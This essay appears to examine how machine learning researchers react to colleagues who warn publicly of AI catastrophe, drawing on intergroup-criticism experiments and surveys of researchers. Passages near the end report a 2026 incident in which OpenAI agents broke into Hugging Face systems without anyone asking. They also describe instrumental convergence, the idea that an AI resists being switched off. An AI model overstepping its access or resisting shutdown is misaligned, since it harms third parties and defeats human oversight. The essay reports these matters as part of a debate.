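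Some evidence still supports the identity explanation. In two of the experiments in their conference abstract, Thürmer and McCrea gave people another way to affirm their group's worth, and those people then argued less with the outside critic and performed better on their task. If people objected to outside criticism because it broke a convention about manners, feeling better about their group would not obviously make them object less.

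The convention against outsiders criticizing a group may not apply to AI, because many people think that anyone whose life a technology could end has a right to comment on it. If machine learning researchers agree, a philosopher who warns about AI breaks no convention, and a researcher who gives the same warning loses part of his advantage over the philosopher. If they disagree, journalists and officials may also feel that the philosopher shouldn't be commenting.

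Culture may also matter. Thürmer, Reichert and colleagues preregistered an international test in *Intergroup Sensitivity Across Cultures*, noting that nobody had yet systematically compared the effect between cultures. Most of the experiments described here took place in English-speaking countries, but machine learning is an international field.

### Who else is listening

People expect members to keep their criticism within the group. *Keeping it in‐house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments comparing members who criticised the group to fellow members with those who did so to outsiders. Those who spoke to outsiders aroused more negative feelings and got lower ratings for their personality. Participants also thought these critics had chosen a less appropriate audience and done the group more damage.

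In the third experiment, the effect of speaking to outsiders depended on how strongly people identified with the group. Those who identified moderately agreed less with a critic who spoke to outsiders than with one who spoke in-house, and felt less friendly towards him. Those who identified strongly agreed with him equally in both cases, and felt friendlier towards him when he spoke to outsiders. The theory behind the black sheep effect would predict the reverse, since it holds that the most committed members are the harshest. Perhaps committed members assume that someone who risks criticising the group to outsiders must care about it. This is a guess, and a difference between subgroups in one experiment could be a fluke.

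Those experiments compare one insider with another. Elder, Sutton and Douglas (2005), in *Keeping it to ourselves*, compared an insider with an outsider, which is closer to the comparison between the colleague and the philosopher. The insider had an advantage when the criticism was private, but not when the critic was clearly addressing a large public audience. In a second experiment, with only inside critics, people took the criticism worse and thought less of the critic if his audience came from outside the group.

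### When the group feels threatened

In *Keeping it to ourselves*, the insider lost his advantage because of the audience he chose, but he can also lose it for reasons he doesn't control. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which people who felt that their group was under threat were no more open to criticism from a member than from an outsider. Threat made them more suspicious of the member's motives.

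This fits the explanation based on constructive intent. If an insider's advantage comes from the assumption that he means well, he will lose it when people doubt his intentions, even if his words and qualifications stay the same. Machine learning researchers who expect hostile laws or a loss of funding might wonder whether a colleague who warns of catastrophe is seeking favour with the people who threaten them.

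In a final experiment, Adelman and Dasgupta reminded people of the importance of dissent and free speech, which made the criticism more persuasive despite a high level of threat. Scientific training might serve as a similar reminder, because it teaches scientists to welcome criticism. But students also hear a lot about free speech, and the reminder in the experiment still made a difference.

### The critic's record and attachment

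People also consider a critic's past behavior. In two studies reported in *Responses to within‐group criticism* (Tarrant and Campbell, 2007), participants responded to criticism from group members who had previously kept or broken a group norm. They judged critics who had broken a norm more negatively and were more sensitive to anything those members said about the group, including praise.

Two perceptions seemed to explain this: whether the comment violated what the group expected of its members, and whether the critic identified with the group. In the first study, a critic's past conduct mattered only to people who identified strongly with the group. Strong identifiers had also been the friendliest to public critics in Hornsey's experiment. They may therefore give a critic more credit for speaking out if his record is good and less if it is bad, though no single experiment shows both.

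This suggests that colleagues will receive a machine learning researcher's first warning better than his later ones. If they see the first as a breach of their norms, he has a record of breaking norms by the time he gives the second. A researcher who did thirty years of conventional work before speaking has an advantage over one who was already known for unusual opinions.

How a group takes criticism from a member also depends on how attached that member is to the group. *Responding to Group-Directed Criticism* (Ma, 2019) describes an experiment by Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe (2004) in which people thought a strongly attached member was more constructive than either an outsider or a member with little attachment. How constructive they thought the critic was affected how negative they found the criticism and how much they agreed with it.

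Hornsey and Imani found that inexperience also counts against a member, so a newcomer's criticism of the group will probably get a poor hearing. The black sheep literature suggests the opposite. In experiments by Pinto and others (2010), people judged full members who expressed a deviant opinion more harshly than they judged new or marginal members who did so.

The two findings are compatible, because the ignorance that excuses a newcomer for breaking a norm also gives people a reason to ignore his criticism. A doctoral student who warns about AI could escape blame but change nobody's mind, while an eminent researcher should have more influence and attract more anger.

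### Disliked critics who change what people do

So far, this section has judged critics by whether people like them or agree with them. But someone who campaigns for safer AI may care more about whether researchers change what they do, and outside critics seem to be better at changing behavior than their ratings suggest.

Rabinovich and Morton (2010), in *Who says we are bad people?*, compared criticism that blamed a group's character with criticism that blamed its circumstances. In their first two studies, outside critics were more effective when they blamed the group's character, while critics from inside the group were equally effective whichever they blamed. In the third study, blaming the group's character gave outside critics an advantage only when other outsiders could see how participants responded. Concern for the group's image seemed to explain this. People who feared looking bad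 in front of others were more willing to act.

In a 2015 study by the same researchers, which Ireland and colleagues summarise, outside critics did more than inside ones to change people's intentions to help the environment, especially when they blamed the group's norms and values. But Ireland and colleagues could not reproduce this with race. They asked students how willing they were to act on the problem the critic had named, for example by volunteering with a drug abuse prevention organisation. Willingness did not depend on whether the critic belonged to the students' group (p = 0.26 across the four types of critic).

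There are two reasons to give the failure less weight. Students answered an online questionnaire with nobody from another group watching, and Rabinovich and Morton had found in 2010 that what an outsider blamed mattered only when there was an audience. The measure was also an imperfect test of their theory, because a student can agree that his group has a drug problem and still not want to give up his Saturdays. But the study was much larger than most in this field, and the researchers had preregistered it.

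Evidence also suggests that members can do more than outsiders to change behaviour. Ireland and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Thürmer and others about eating less meat. People showed more interest in information about sustainable behaviour when the criticism came from a fellow meat eater than from a vegan. A machine learning researcher who warns about AI is rather like the meat eater, since he has taken part in what he criticises.

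If Rabinovich and Morton are right, a philosopher who calls machine learning researchers reckless in front of a large audience could make himself unpopular and still get laboratories to adopt new precautions. Researchers might adopt them to protect their image, without coming to believe that the danger is real.

### Can both effects be true?

In the notation used earlier, with R for the average rating of a person, the intergroup sensitivity effect is

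R(in-group critic) > R(out-group critic).

If criticising the group breaks its norms, the critic is a deviant, and the black sheep effect predicts that the group will judge a critic from inside more harshly than one from outside. Ma summarises three reasons, offered by Hornsey and others, why critics might be a special case. First, critics offer a group the chance to improve, whereas the deviants in black sheep experiments are mostly unattractive or incompetent. Second, the threat that criticism poses to social identity may be unusual because it comes with that chance. Third, people may feel threatened by the group's weakness rather than by the critic who draws attention to it.

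Ma instead proposed that both effects operate and that which is stronger depends on the circumstances. The first of her model's two parts concerns the audience. She predicted that people would feel their group's public image was most threatened when a member criticised it in front of outsiders, who would learn of both a fault in the group and a disloyal member. They would feel it was least threatened when a member criticised it in-house, and criticism from outsiders would fall in between.

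The second part concerns accuracy. Ma expected people to think better of a member's intentions than an outsider's when a criticism is accurate. When it is inaccurate, people can excuse an outsider as ignorant, but a member ought to know better. Ma therefore expected people to see a member who makes a false criticism as the least constructive critic, particularly if they cared a lot about the group. Together, these predictions imply that the black sheep effect should replace the intergroup sensitivity effect when a member criticises his group publicly or falsely.

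To test the model, Ma analysed the answers of 457 American citizens recruited online. Each read one social media post criticising Americans, written by either James Smith, an American, or Zhang Wei, who was Chinese. The post appeared either in a closed Facebook group made up mostly of Americans or on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. It said either that Americans are obsessed with guns or that they have no culture. Americans in pilot studies had found the claim about guns more accurate.

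The critic's nationality had no significant effect, alone or in combination with the audience or the accuracy of the claim. Neither the black sheep effect nor the intergroup sensitivity effect appeared in any condition, so the results did not support the model's central idea.

Audience and accuracy mattered whoever the critic was. People thought a post on the Chinese network did more harm to America's image (β = 0.15, where β is a standardised coefficient and zero means no relationship). They thought the critic less constructive when the claim was inaccurate (β = −0.37). The more constructive they thought him, the more they liked him (β = 0.56) and agreed with him (β = 0.35).

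Ma suggests that a Chinese critic may have seemed well placed to criticise Americans about guns and culture, since nobody would accuse China of the same faults. This could have cancelled the usual prejudice against an outsider. Other experiments with similar methods have found the usual effect, so the particular combination of critic and criticism may explain its absence here.

The sample size also limits what the experiment can rule out. With about 228 people judging each critic, Ma had an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of 0.26 standard deviations. She would probably have noticed an insider's advantage as large as the 0.41 that Ireland and colleagues found for comments among European Americans. But to show that the audience changes the insider's advantage, she had to compare four groups of about 114 people each, and could reliably detect only a change of about 0.5 or more.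 She could easily have missed a change of 0.3, enough to turn a small advantage into a small disadvantage.

Her results support the idea that unwelcome criticism can work. People who felt the post questioned American competence or morality were more willing to act on it (β = 0.40). Those who felt it unfairly lumped them in with other Americans were less willing (β = −0.32). Angrier people were also more willing (β = 0.23). Ma describes the opposite relationship for anger in her text, but the coefficient is positive, as was the correlation in one of her pilot studies. She measured these feelings rather than inducing them, so they may not have caused the willingness to act.

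A simpler explanation of both effects would be that people think less of anyone who breaks a norm that applies to them. Suppose people believe that members may criticise the group in-house and that outsiders shouldn't criticise it. They will then prefer a member who criticises in-house to an outsider who criticises, because only the outsider has broken a norm. A member who takes his criticism to outsiders also breaks a norm, so he loses that advantage. People would rate him below the outsider only if he had broken a norm that binds members but not outsiders, such as a duty to raise concerns with colleagues first.

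Thürmer and McCrea's findings about bystanders fit this account, as does the disapproval Hornsey's participants felt for members who chose an outside audience. Ma's experiment doesn't support it, since the American lost nothing by posting on a Chinese network. But Ma did not ask whether her participants thought Americans should keep their complaints about guns at home, and many probably didn't think so.

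### What this predicts for a public warning

The table lists the reaction to expect under each condition. Some rows compare the insider with an outsider and others with another insider, because the comparison differs between experiments.

| Condition | Expected reaction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A member criticises a secure group in-house | People agree with him more than with an outsider, and often like him more | Many experiments, some large and preregistered |
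| A member addresses a large public | He does no better than an outsider | One experiment by Elder and colleagues |
| A member chooses an audience of outsiders | He does worse than if he had kept it in-house, except perhaps with committed members | The 2005 experiments by Hornsey and colleagues, and one by Elder and colleagues |
| The group feels threatened | A member does no better than an outsider, but reminders about dissent help | Adelman and Dasgupta |
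| The member has broken norms before | He does worse than a member with a clean record | Tarrant and Campbell |
| The member seems inexperienced or half-hearted about the group | He loses some or all of his advantage | Hornsey and Imani, and an experiment that Ma describes |
| The criticism seems false | People think any critic less constructive | Ma |
| An outsider blames the group's character while others watch | People may change more than their dislike of him suggests | Rabinovich and Morton, but Ireland and colleagues found no effect of who the critic was |
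| A norm binds members but not outsiders | A member may do worse than an outsider | The theory behind the black sheep effect, with mixed results |

A researcher who warns governments and the press that AI could cause a catastrophe meets several of the unfavourable conditions. His audience is large and consists mostly of outsiders. Some of them can pass laws that restrict his colleagues' work, so the warning itself may make his colleagues feel threatened. If he repeats it, he acquires a record of criticism, and if he has resigned in order to speak, colleagues may doubt that he still cares about the field.

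In the experiments that compared an insider with an outsider, conditions like these lowered the insider's rating to the outsider's level but not below it. So colleagues will most likely rate a researcher who warns in public about as highly as a philosopher who does the same. For them to rate the researcher lower, there would have to be a norm that applies only to researchers.

The same researcher should do better with the same message at a closed workshop. If he had an advantage of 0.4 standard deviations over the philosopher, then about 61% of the time a colleague who had heard him would think better of the message than one who had heard the philosopher.

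All of this assumes that colleagues take the warning as criticism of themselves. A researcher can say that a kind of AI system is dangerous without saying that the people who build it are reckless, and some colleagues will hear only a technical claim. They then have no group to defend, so the experiments on criticism are little help in predicting how they will respond. Others will hear an accusation however he words it, because they build such systems for a living.

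## Does machine learning have norms that a warning of catastrophe breaks?

The black sheep effect can apply here only if machine learning has a prescriptive norm against warning of catastrophe. Several surveys have measured how likely machine learning researchers think a catastrophe is. None of those described here covered whether researchers should avoid sharing that opinion with the press, so we have to infer any such norm from other things researchers say and do.

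A warning of catastrophe might break a norm of openness, if it leads to secrecy about methods and models. It might also break a norm of optimism, if researchers think they ought to speak well of their technology, but the evidence for such a norm is weak. Researchers do seem to disapprove of claims that go beyond the evidence, and a warning of catastrophe can easily look like such a claim.

### What researchers believe

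AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the organisers removed people invited by mistake.

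The survey asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 people gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describe the previous survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered it, and their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion could have moved the median from 5% to 10%. The smaller rise in the mean is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed.

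These numbers make some public warnings look less extreme, because a one in ten chance of disaster is not an unusual estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. His claim is stronger than the median answer, which had no deadline and also covered outcomes short of extinction.

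He may still be unusual in treating this as the main problem. In the 2024 survey, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their primary concern. Asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

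*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring a norm. It surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78%). Because the statement is about what researchers should do, this agreement is evidence against a norm that forbids concern.

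Yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Since 77% agreed with the other statement, at least 20% agreed with both. These people think their colleagues should worry about catastrophe but might still think badly of one who sounded alarmed.

Many of Field's respondents knew little about the arguments for the danger. One such argument is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

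Field suggests that much scepticism comes from this unfamiliarity. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

### Are the surveys biased?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that people would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. He thought almost any answer based on that assumption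 could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully.

Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out AI ethics conferences. She suspected that the people who answered were more junior than those who didn't. Others worried about AI Impacts' funding from supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival.

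AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. If questions about extinction had driven sceptics away, more people would probably have dropped out. The median was also 5% among those who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so it's unlikely that the result came from people already committed to worrying about AI.

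It doesn't fully answer Dietterich. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about the subject has no settled estimate to report, so the question may have led them to think a few per cent was a sensible answer. AI Impacts got similar results with four versions of the question, but all four versions mentioned extinction or something as bad.

Who chooses to answer a survey can change the result a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Self-selection may also bias results in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Results also depend on how a survey defines catastrophe. In *Prioritization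 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

The 51% who gave a probability of at least 10% in the 2024 survey were about 760 people, or just under 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger negligible, hundreds of published researchers still take it seriously. The 51% figure represents the whole field only to the extent that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

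### Why a worried researcher might object to a warning

A machine learning researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still believe that nobody should present such a number to the public as expert knowledge. Similarly, a seismologist who privately suspects that a city will soon have a large earthquake can object without hypocrisy when a colleague says so on television, if he thinks that scientists should not announce guesses.

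Some objections to the AI Impacts survey imply a standard of this kind. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that such notions were a smokescreen for more urgent problems. By this standard, a researcher should explain how the harm would happen and should not distract people from harms AI already causes.

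One of Field's respondents reacted similarly to a passage that extrapolated from past trends, writing, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." Besides disagreeing, the respondent implied that anyone who argues this way isn't thinking like a scientist.

Such a norm might apply more strictly to researchers than to philosophers. Field cites the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an "engineering" approach, which starts from existing systems and their failures, from a "philosophy" approach, which uses thought experiments about far more advanced systems. Reasoning about an imaginary superintelligence is normal work for a philosopher, but a machine learning researcher who does it may seem to have abandoned the standards of his profession. A black sheep reaction to a public warning would require a norm that applies only to insiders, and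 this is the most plausible candidate. However, the evidence for it is a handful of remarks, and nobody has tested whether researchers hold philosophers to a lower standard.

The profession allows arguments about catastrophe. Some conferences have a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) lists one by Kulveit, Douglas and others, "Humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment", which ICML, one of the field's main conferences, accepted in 2025. If the field had a norm against stating that conclusion at all, ICML would probably not have accepted the paper.

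### Do researchers know what their colleagues think?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold another. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they themselves were. Students who disliked the custom could go along with it because each thought they were in the minority.

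Suppose that 51 of 100 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and that each would say so if he expected at least 40 colleagues to agree. Because nobody speaks, each concludes that only 20 would agree. All 51 stay silent, which seems to confirm the estimate. If a few speak anyway and the others raise their estimates to at least 40, all the rest may speak too. A norm of silence that rests on this mistake can therefore collapse within days, even if it has looked strong for years.

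Researchers misjudge their colleagues' opinions. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing and also asked them to predict the results. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues thought that scaling up existing methods could solve real-world problems, and how many thought benchmarks were useful. They underestimated support for interdisciplinary science and for building knowledge of linguistic structure into systems. Perhaps they mistook the field's most visible opinions for typical ones.

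The same survey found respondents almost evenly divided on the importance of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's. But the mistakes that Michael and colleagues single out concern methods and research priorities, not danger. The survey also took place in mid-2022, before ChatGPT made the risks of AI a common topic of conversation. The survey makes pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe plausible but doesn't show that it exists, and researchers could just as well overestimate their colleagues' fears as underestimate them.

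Silence at the AI companies may be of a different kind. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press but express fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If he is right, the staff know what their colleagues think and hold back only from outsiders. That would be a norm of keeping criticism in-house, and correcting mistaken beliefs about colleagues would not weaken it.

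To distinguish these possibilities, a survey would have to ask researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether a colleague who thinks it likely should say so in public, and how they expect other researchers to answer both questions.

### Academics, company staff and safety specialists

The norm probably differs between parts of the field. Field compared average answers from three groups on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

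| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers responded to the first three statements differently from academics and people in industry, who differed little from each other. People in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, so there is no sign in these responses that they resent it.

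The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of 1/7 and those for industry researchers are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that these groups are tiny, with seven and fourteen people. Most of the safety researchers also came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which funded the study. We can trust the large gap between safety researchers and the rest more than the small differences between academic and industry researchers.

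"Industry" here means anyone who works on machine learning in a company, and few of these people build the most advanced systems. The AI Impacts survey doesn't make up for the lack of data on those who do. Portfolio notes that it probably under-represents staff at the leading laboratories, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample.

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech report on the interviews, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives two interviewees' estimates of the chance of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10% or more. Palisade says that it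 found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some staff will say such things on camera, but not how their colleagues feel about it.

### GPT-2 and the norm of openness

Machine learning has a strong norm of publishing research freely. In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers pledged not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge readers for access. The pledge is good evidence that the norm is prescriptive, because the signatories threatened a sanction and didn't just describe their own habits.

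In February 2019 OpenAI came into conflict with that norm over GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The company published a paper about it and released a small version. It held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

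Many researchers were angry. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Others joked that the company should change its name, or suspected it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Some praised OpenAI for raising the question of misuse before any harm was done. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, also in August. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

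Critics who accused OpenAI of seeking publicity were derogating its motives. But OpenAI had both made an alarming claim and refused to share a model. The pledge of 2018 suggests that the refusal alone would have annoyed many researchers. We can't tell how they would have reacted if OpenAI had issued the same warning and released everything. The warning was also about spam and propaganda, not human extinction.

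Free publication is also different from willingness to hear criticism, though people call both "openness." A researcher can warn of catastrophe and still publish all his code, and if his colleagues value open debate, they have a reason to hear him out. His views conflict with the norm of free publication only if he concludes that some models or methods should stay secret.

That conclusion remains controversial in 2026, mainly over open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and modify the models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models closed. The case for keeping models closed is that developers cannot recall parameters once they publish them, and that people who download them can remove the safeguards.

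An incident in July 2026 strengthened the case on the other side. AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the tools' built-in safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which contained the agents. The incident is also evidence of how dangerous capable agents can be, so both sides can cite it.

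Academics have a practical interest in this dispute because few universities can afford to train large models, and many of their researchers depend on open ones. Academics who react badly to a colleague's warning may be more worried about losing the models they work with than about the reputation of machine learning.

### When the heads of companies warn

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr reports that he called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and told his staff that he was open to slowing down. More than 1,250 AI researchers had signed a staff letter on the same theme, *Pacing the Frontier*.

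ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He also said that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons.

These statements were less sudden than they seemed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both told the World Economic Forum earlier that year that they favoured a slower pace but doubted countries could agree on one. According to the Bloomberg article, people who predict disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the summer's incidents brought their fears to a wider public.

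Employees of Anthropic or OpenAI can hardly embarrass their employer now by saying that AI is dangerous and that the industry should slow down, because the heads of both companies have said much the same. They may still break a norm by saying that their own company should stop even if its rivals don't. SMARTmania reports that Irving made this argument against Amodei's proposal, saying that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

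Company heads may also get the "deviance credit" that Abrams and colleagues attribute to leaders. If so, Amodei could publish his essay without weakening the norm for a junior researcher. Academics don't work for him, so his opinion has less influence on what they think a researcher should say.

A poll by the news site Cybernews gives some idea of opinion outside the companies. Between 1 and 9 October, Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped.

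In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34% had preferred a slower pace. Some of the difference may be real, but AI Impacts asked about the global pace of AI in general, while Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone is about plus or minus ten percentage points.

About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run. At least one in ten must have believed both, so a researcher can warn of catastrophe and still be optimistic about AI.

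## How did colleagues receive the famous researchers who warned?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known machine learning researchers to have warned that AI could end in catastrophe. Many colleagues have disputed their warnings, but few have attacked the two men. Those colleagues have used their harshest language about company heads and effective altruists. The black sheep effect would predict harsher treatment of fellow researchers than of outsiders, though both men have advantages that most researchers lack.

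### Two changes of mind

In the 1980s Hinton helped popularise backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by working backwards from their errors. He, Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on such networks when most AI researchers preferred other approaches. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. As late as 2022, according to VentureBeat, Hinton and LeCun were defending the technology against critics who said it had "hit a wall".

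Hinton had worked for Google since 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. He left in May 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it. Sara Brown of the MIT Sloan School of Management adds that he left partly because of his age and a change of mind about how human and digital intelligence compare.

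He has since put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to the Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika. In 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, is the only one of the three who never took a job with a technology giant. For years he had spoken about nearer dangers, such as autonomous weapons and biased data. In spring 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. In May he said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though more optimistic, according to another report in Fortune (2023). That autumn he wrote in a Canadian newspaper that the risks kept him up at night. That year he put the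 chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%.

Both men also signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 AI scientists signed it, so the two had many colleagues on their side from the start.

### Objections to the argument

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). But he disputes that present methods will lead there, that such machines would want power, and that they would arrive suddenly.

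LeCun's technical argument is about large language models, which learn by predicting the next word. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video, so he thinks a system must learn to ignore most details and predict only what is predictable. He also argues that a language model has no "world model", meaning a way to predict the results of an action. Without one, he says, it can't plan well and fails on questions unlike those in its training. He made this case on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (May 2026), an episode whose full title ends "Why Hinton is Wrong".

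Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* reported that LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over is "a projection of human nature on machines". On this view, people want to dominate each other because of how they evolved, and machines have no such history. The usual reply, called instrumental convergence, is that a machine could have reason to resist being switched off even without a human desire for power.

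LeCun added in Seoul in October 2026 that no superhuman system will appear overnight, because AI advances gradually and in many fields. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. His remarks appear in the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 tests this position, because OpenAI's agents carried out a long, coordinated break-in that nobody had asked for. LeCun blames their developers. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed" and called such incidents totally preventable. He may be right that nothing in the attack required a machine with desires of its own. But preventable accidents still happen, and a warning about loss of control applies whether the agents were rebelling or merely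 badly contained.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, wrote in his newsletter in 2023 that AI had real risks, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, but that he struggled to see how it could make people extinct. He also thinks AI does a great deal of good, for instance by improving health care and making cars safer. If he is right, slowing AI down would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and an unexplained danger is a poor reason to accept them.

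Other objections were similar. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models, called the fears "detached from the reality" of what AI could do. An essay in Noema argued that a rogue AI would face many physical limits and that researchers would have several chances to stop it.

Bengio applied the demand for evidence to LeCun's confidence that AI won't wipe people out, saying "he doesn't know — nobody knows", according to Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). Each side accuses the other of claiming more than anyone can know. If machine learning has a norm against such claims, it applies to confident reassurance as well as to alarm, although critics seem to invoke it more often against alarm.

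### Do the warnings serve large companies?

In October 2023 Ng told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were "lying" about some risks of AI to bring in strict regulation and shut out competitors. In his newsletter he wrote that his greatest fear was that overhyped risks would let lobbyists get rules passed that "suppress open-source and crush innovation".

If a government requires a licence and an expensive audit for every capable model, a company with billions in revenue can afford both, but a university or a start-up may not be able to. If the law also makes developers legally responsible for whatever people do with a model, nobody can safely publish one, and everyone else has to rent AI from a few firms. LeCun thought this would itself be a catastrophe, because "a small number of companies will control AI".

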